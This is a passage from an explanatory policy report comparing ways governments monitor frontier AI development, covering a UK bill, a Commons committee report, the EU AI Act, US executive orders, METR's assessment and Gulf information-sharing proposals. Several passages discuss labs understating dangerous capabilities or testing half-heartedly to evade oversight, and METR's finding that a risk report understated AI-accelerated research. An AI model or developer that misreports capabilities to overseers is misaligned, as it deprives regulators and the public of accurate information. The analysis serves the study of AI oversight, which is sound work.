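Smith also argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could lose timely access to them if it made itself a difficult market. Losing access could hinder work such as the government's own programme, in which departments used frontier AI in two pilots to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in their code. Smith cites GovAI research which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. These figures suggest a real but fairly modest loss of access, with a gap of four percentage points between the UK and the EU. Britain had no law on frontier AI when its 7% arose, so that figure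 cannot show how much this clause would add.

The drawbacks of these powers would probably depend on how officials used them. A lab that already lets AISI test its models would lose little if the same tests became compulsory. But it might delay a British launch if it faced an open-ended inspection whose results several foreign governments could see. Companies that had cooperated least would have the most to fear from the powers, which are partly intended to put pressure on them.

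Other critics thought the bill too weak. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones had proposed a separate clause on standards, inspection and enforcement powers for AISI, according to UK Parliament's list of Lords amendments. On 16 November, the Lords' National Resilience Committee concluded that the bill as a whole fell short of the security standards the country needed. The committee wanted regulation to have a wider scope and regulators to have enough resources to enforce it, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

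Martin reported that the bill, which had been in development for more than five years, faced a major vote eight days later, on 24 November. Smith had therefore underestimated the time left for scrutiny, but may have been right about how little of it Parliament would spend on AI. Because the bill began in the Commons, anything the Lords add needs MPs' agreement to become law.

### Guardrails for growth

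The day after Narayan's October statement, MPs questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. They then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how the companies worked with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials. On 7 September, the committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee (2026), had complained that AISI had still not confirmed a meeting almost two months after being asked for one in July. AISI has reasons to be discreet because it depends on companies' confidence, but if Parliament cannot question it, nobody outside government can judge whether its access is worth having.

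The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but finds that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute is an example of the problem with access. The 2023 proposal hardly addressed how to ensure action after a disagreement, because its experts would only have made recommendations.

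The committee's report lists ten gaps in Britain's framework, three of which directly concern information. One is the lack of statutory powers for model access. The government's clause could partly fill that gap, but the committee still listed it a month after ministers tabled the clause, when the bill was not yet law. A power that depends on a model's use in essential services could also leave out a dangerous model that no British utility had bought.

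The committee also notes that companies do not have to supply safety evidence before release. If they did, a company would have to show why its model was safe enough, and AISI would not have to find every problem itself in whatever time the company allowed. Such a requirement would be closer to the training run report than AISI's testing is, because it would draw on evaluations that only the lab had the time or staff to run. It would also be more demanding than the report, because Mulani and Whittlestone asked labs only to report their results, not to show that their models were safe enough.

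Mandatory incident reporting, another of the gaps, would inform officials about failures that have already happened. The reports can still help officials anticipate problems if companies must also report accidents inside their labs, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The committee separately calls for controls on training and on companies' internal use of models before release, a period that pre-release testing tends to miss.

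The committee acknowledges the biggest practical difficulty, which is that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. Britain has some influence over companies with offices, staff and customers in London, but very little over a Chinese developer that publishes an open-weight model for anyone to download. Testing such a model after its release would not allow Britain to recall it. The committee proposes combining domestic law with a global convention on AI safety, which it wants Britain to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

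On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, took questions on AI from Liam Byrne, the committee's chair. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records Burnham reading from a letter AISI had sent the day before. AISI warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development", and that nobody could be sure how far this would go. Mulani and Whittlestone had hoped a technical team would pass its conclusions to people who could act on them, much as AISI did here. But much of the acceleration AISI described happens inside labs before there is a finished model to test, and Britain still had no law requiring labs to report on it.

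## How does the scheme compare with other ways of monitoring AI, including Mulani's later ones?

Mulani and Whittlestone's scheme would have given a government unusually early information about new models but almost no power to act on it. Other proposals balance information and power differently, including two that Whittlestone helped to write. The first, from 2021, placed no demands on companies, and the second, from July 2023, would have let a regulator punish them.

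### Governments that measure AI for themselves

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Whittlestone and Anthropic's Clark, starts from the same complaint as the 2023 proposal, that governments learn too little about AI and learn it too late. They predicted that new products would keep surprising policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". But they wanted governments to do the measuring themselves, by counting research papers, tracking scores on public benchmarks and testing products already on sale. A footnote rules out privileged access to companies' internal information, so officials would see only what an ordinary customer could.

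Whittlestone and Clark modelled their proposal partly on a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that they worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. The pair wanted governments to run such tests continuously, so that companies would know someone was watching and fix their products.

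This approach has advantages over training run reports because no lab can opt out and officials hold no commercial secrets that could leak. Its weakness is that officials cannot test a model until someone is selling it. Whittlestone and Clark thought officials could partly make up for this because AI researchers published so openly. They also pointed to scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it, as a rough guide to future systems. When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in 2023, it removed some of the public data this plan relied on, which made the case for asking labs directly much stronger.

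### Reports that a regulator can act on

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published a month after the information-sharing proposal, treated reporting as one of three parts of a regulatory system, alongside safety standards and a means of enforcing them. A regulator would learn about frontier models through registration, disclosure and protected whistleblowers. It could then penalise a company that broke the standards, or refuse it a licence to deploy a model and perhaps to develop one. The paper's 24 authors included Whittlestone and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorses every claim, according to a note in the paper.

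Suppose a lab reports that its unreleased model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Under Mulani and Whittlestone's scheme, a team of three would send a recommendation to security officials, who could ask the lab to wait, whereas a licensing authority could require it to. But that power would give the lab a stronger reason to avoid looking for the capability or to understate it. Anderljung and colleagues partly address this problem with minimum standards that would require labs to test for dangerous capabilities and bring in outside experts, though a lab could still test half-heartedly.

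The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also called for reporting duties in the UK in 2023. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and treats reporting as a way for governments to know when to restrain AI development. It calls for laws requiring companies to report capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of hardware, and pays particular attention to AI that can automate AI research. It acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. That is a bigger problem for a government that wants to halt a project than for one that only wants to prepare for it, because a mistaken halt does far more harm than an unnecessary contingency plan.

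*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out in more detail who should receive which information. Only governments would receive information about current and planned training runs, such as compute, data and training methods. Information about test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to other developers and to independent experts, who would advise both governments and companies. Developers would have to share their own information to receive any from other developers.

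This gives labs a reason to take part that the 2023 proposal lacks, since labs reporting to the Office for Artificial Intelligence would have got little back except goodwill. It also spreads sensitive facts more widely. If a lab reports that a model can find serious flaws in common software, every competitor learns that such a model is possible. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, because a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a capability.

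Kolt and colleagues suggest several ways to get companies to report honestly. In a voluntary scheme, each company could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as it reported in good faith. In a compulsory one, the law could protect companies from liability for what they disclosed and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. Kolt and colleagues are vaguer than Mulani and Whittlestone about timing, leaving open whether reports should be due on fixed dates or when a model reaches some level of capability.

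Kolt and colleagues thank Mulani for comments and cite Whittlestone and Clark's paper but not the 2023 proposal. Mulani evidently took part in the discussion, but that does not show that the proposal shaped their framework.

### What American and European law has required

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that made reporting compulsory in the United States for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of genetic sequences. Developers had to tell the federal government about their training activities, who held the model's weights, and the results of adversarial safety tests. Kolt and colleagues note that the order did not settle exactly what the reports should contain. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also have covered training runs planned for the next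 six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

The American scheme would have given officials even earlier notice than Mulani and Whittlestone wanted, and it had legal force. It lasted less than fifteen months because it depended on a president's order rather than an Act of Congress. A voluntary British pilot would have been at least as easy for a new government to drop.

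The European Union set its duties in legislation, the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Labs plan their compute in advance, so on a strict reading a lab that settled its plans on 1 January for a run starting on 1 March would have to give notice by mid-January. This is the closest existing legal requirement to the first training run report, though the notice has to include much less information.

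The developer must also document the model's compute, training time, energy use, data and testing, and give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office if asked. It must report serious incidents without being asked. The Commission can test models itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose fines. The duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so a lab could argue that they do not cover a model it uses only internally.

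Both sets of rules start from compute for the same reason the 2023 scheme would have had to. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk, so it works best as a first filter before closer assessment.

The choice of filter greatly affects which models are covered. The hypothetical training run of 6.2×10²⁵ FLOP described earlier would have fallen outside the American order but is covered by the European rules. Had the American order survived, it would also have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, going by what Kaplan wrote about their training compute. The EU's lower threshold is more useful for now, though it will cover more and more models that are far from the frontier.

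The European rules also weaken Mulani and Whittlestone's worry that redundant reporting would reduce the quality of what labs share, because a lab that has already documented a model for the EU could send the UK government much the same file with little extra work.

### Access by agreement

In June 2026, an American executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted the pre-deployment report at about the same stage, but officials would learn nothing from such access before a model is trained.

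Companies are also under much more pressure to cooperate with the American framework than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. A company has good reason to volunteer information when it knows the government can force its product off the market, and Britain has no comparable power over an American lab.

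Companies' own promises are much looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives half marks for information sharing to a framework whose wording is Google DeepMind's, because the framework relies on phrases such as "may" and "aim to". The company aims to tell the authorities about a model that poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and may include test results and plans for reducing the danger. These would make up a good part of a training run report. But the promise takes effect only once the company has decided that the danger is serious and that its safeguards have not dealt with it, which leaves little time to prepare.

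METR's *Independent Assessment* of Anthropic in October 2026 shows what an outsider can learn with deeper access. METR used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

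This last finding is a problem for any scheme that relies on reports written by labs. Anthropic is more open than most of its competitors, yet outside experts with access to the data thought its account was too mild. A small British team reading a similar report might well have accepted it. Mulani and Whittlestone's scheme would have worked better if the team could also ask for the data behind a claim.

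Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public cannot judge the estimate as well as METR can. The redactions would matter less to a government whose officials saw the full version. But METR works by invitation and cannot order a lab to slow down, so its influence depends on publishing findings that others take seriously.

| Scheme | Who informs whom | What and when | Compulsion | What the recipient can do |
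|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulani and Whittlestone | Labs inform a small government team | Compute and test results, from before training until after release | None | Make recommendations |
| Whittlestone and Clark | Government gathers its own data | Published research and products on sale, continuously | None needed | Test products, follow trends, direct funding |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Labs inform a regulator | Development, models and uses | Legal | Enforce standards, perhaps refuse licences |
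| Kolt and colleagues | Labs inform government, other labs and experts | Training plans for government only; risks and safeguards for all; timing left open | Voluntary or legal | Change policy or safety practice |
| US order, 2023–2025 | Labs inform the federal government | Training activity, control of weights, safety tests | Legal, until revoked | Prepare; the order gave no power to block a model |
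| EU AI Act | Developers inform the Commission | Notice at 10²⁵ FLOP, documents on request, serious incidents | Legal, with fines | Test, restrict or withdraw models |
| US framework, 2026 | Labs give the government access | Finished models, up to 30 days before release | Voluntary on paper | Test, and use other powers such as export controls |
| METR's assessment | Anthropic gives METR access | Internal data on the pace of research | None | Publish findings, subject to redaction |

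### Sharing between governments

In 2026, Mulani and Kristina Fort, an independent AI governance researcher, proposed that the United States set up a programme to share AI information with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. American companies had agreed to supply both countries with very large numbers of advanced chips, and the Emirates were planning a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Under the proposal, the three governments could tell one another when a major training run would begin and end, how much compute and roughly what data it would use, how they were protecting that data, and what the finished model would probably be able to do.

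Mulani and Fort credit this list to Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher. It almost certainly comes from Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), since the wording is nearly identical. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) is a less likely source, though it describes a scenario in which national AI safety institutes pass on the date when a company intends to start training.

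In the matching paper, Belfield asked how companies could keep the promises they made at the Seoul summit. Companies would give the listed information to their home governments or publish it, so the list began as something much closer to a training run report. It also includes the location and ownership of the computing cluster, the company's security measures, its plans for monitoring the model during training, and the names of the people who would test the model and how long they would have. Belfield does not cite Mulani and Whittlestone.

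Belfield also suggests a useful check based on scaling laws, under which the length of a training run, its compute, the size of its dataset and its expected capabilities should be roughly in proportion. If a lab forecast a large jump in ability from a run no bigger than its last, officials would ask why, and might learn of an error or a better training method. This check has become less reliable as methods have improved. Belfield had already conceded in the 2024 paper that compute-based institutions would make much less sense if algorithms advanced significantly.

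When governments share this information with one another, the US government can pass on only what it knows. Since the 2023 order was revoked, no general federal rule has required labs to report planned runs, so the government would have to negotiate with American companies before it had much to offer. Mulani and Fort expect the programme to take relatively little effort because the three countries already cooperate on defence, but the need for these negotiations alone makes that look optimistic.

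The two schemes also have different purposes. In 2023, Mulani wanted officials to prepare the public, regulators and emergency services for new capabilities. The programme with the Gulf states is meant to protect data centres, chips and models from attack or infiltration. Governments can use dates to work out when a site most needs defending. Test results matter less for this purpose. They made up much of the 2023 report, but Mulani and Fort don't include them in their examples. The Gulf governments would receive a forecast of what a model could do, but might not receive the results once the lab had tested it.

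More recipients also mean more ways for information to leak. Mulani and Fort doubt how far the Emirates have separated their AI industry from China's, noting that holdings in Chinese companies moved from G42, the main Emirati AI company, to an investment fund overseen by G42's chairman. That concern is hard to reconcile with telling the same government when an American lab will train its next model and how capable the lab expects it to be. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) is more careful about sharing with other countries' safety institutes. Thurnherr sorts information into what the British and American institutes should share, what they should withhold, and what they should decide case by case. Mulani and Fort would do well to sort their list the same way.

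Although the sharing would be mutual, the wider plan is mainly for the United States to monitor the Gulf. Mulani and Fort want outside auditors and checks on customers to show the US government how its partners use the new data centres. They also want Congress to appoint a special inspector general who could demand documents from contractors and foreign partners. In 2023, Mulani had relied on labs' goodwill, but here he and Fort want the United States to use its advanced chips as leverage to protect its security and its lead in AI.

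### Supply chains and British dependence

Mulani's publications at Augur are mostly about who controls the inputs to AI, not what labs tell governments. In *AI Supply Chain Strategy During the Trade War* (2025), Mulani argued that American tariffs had made the United States and China riskier partners, and advised other countries to secure talent, capital and AI systems of their own. *Building American Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) advised Washington to fund early-stage chip research for five to ten years at a time, form partnerships with countries that have scarce skills, and screen foreign investors. It listed Arm's influence over chip designs among Britain's strengths. *An Evolving AI Supply Chain* (2025) predicted that the supply chain would spread across more countries over the next decade, although a few cloud companies still controlled most of the computing power.

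Mulani's *Visions of Sovereign AI* (April 2026) summarises a report written with Joshua Brause. The report compares twelve countries and blocs on energy, compute, chips, data, models and critical minerals to judge how much control each has over its AI and how well it could withstand a shock. It rates only the United States and China as fully sovereign. It rates Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as partially sovereign, and Britain and the EU as only "beginning to reduce dependence".

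Mulani does not say what this means for oversight of AI labs, but it may mean that Britain has little leverage over a foreign lab that refuses to report, because Britain needs the lab's models more than the lab needs British customers. That would make a voluntary scheme a more natural choice for Britain than for the United States. The EU is in the same category but has still imposed binding duties on foreign developers, probably because its market is too large for most of them to give up. Britain's market is much smaller, so Britain would have to rely more on what else it can offer, such as AISI's skill at testing models.
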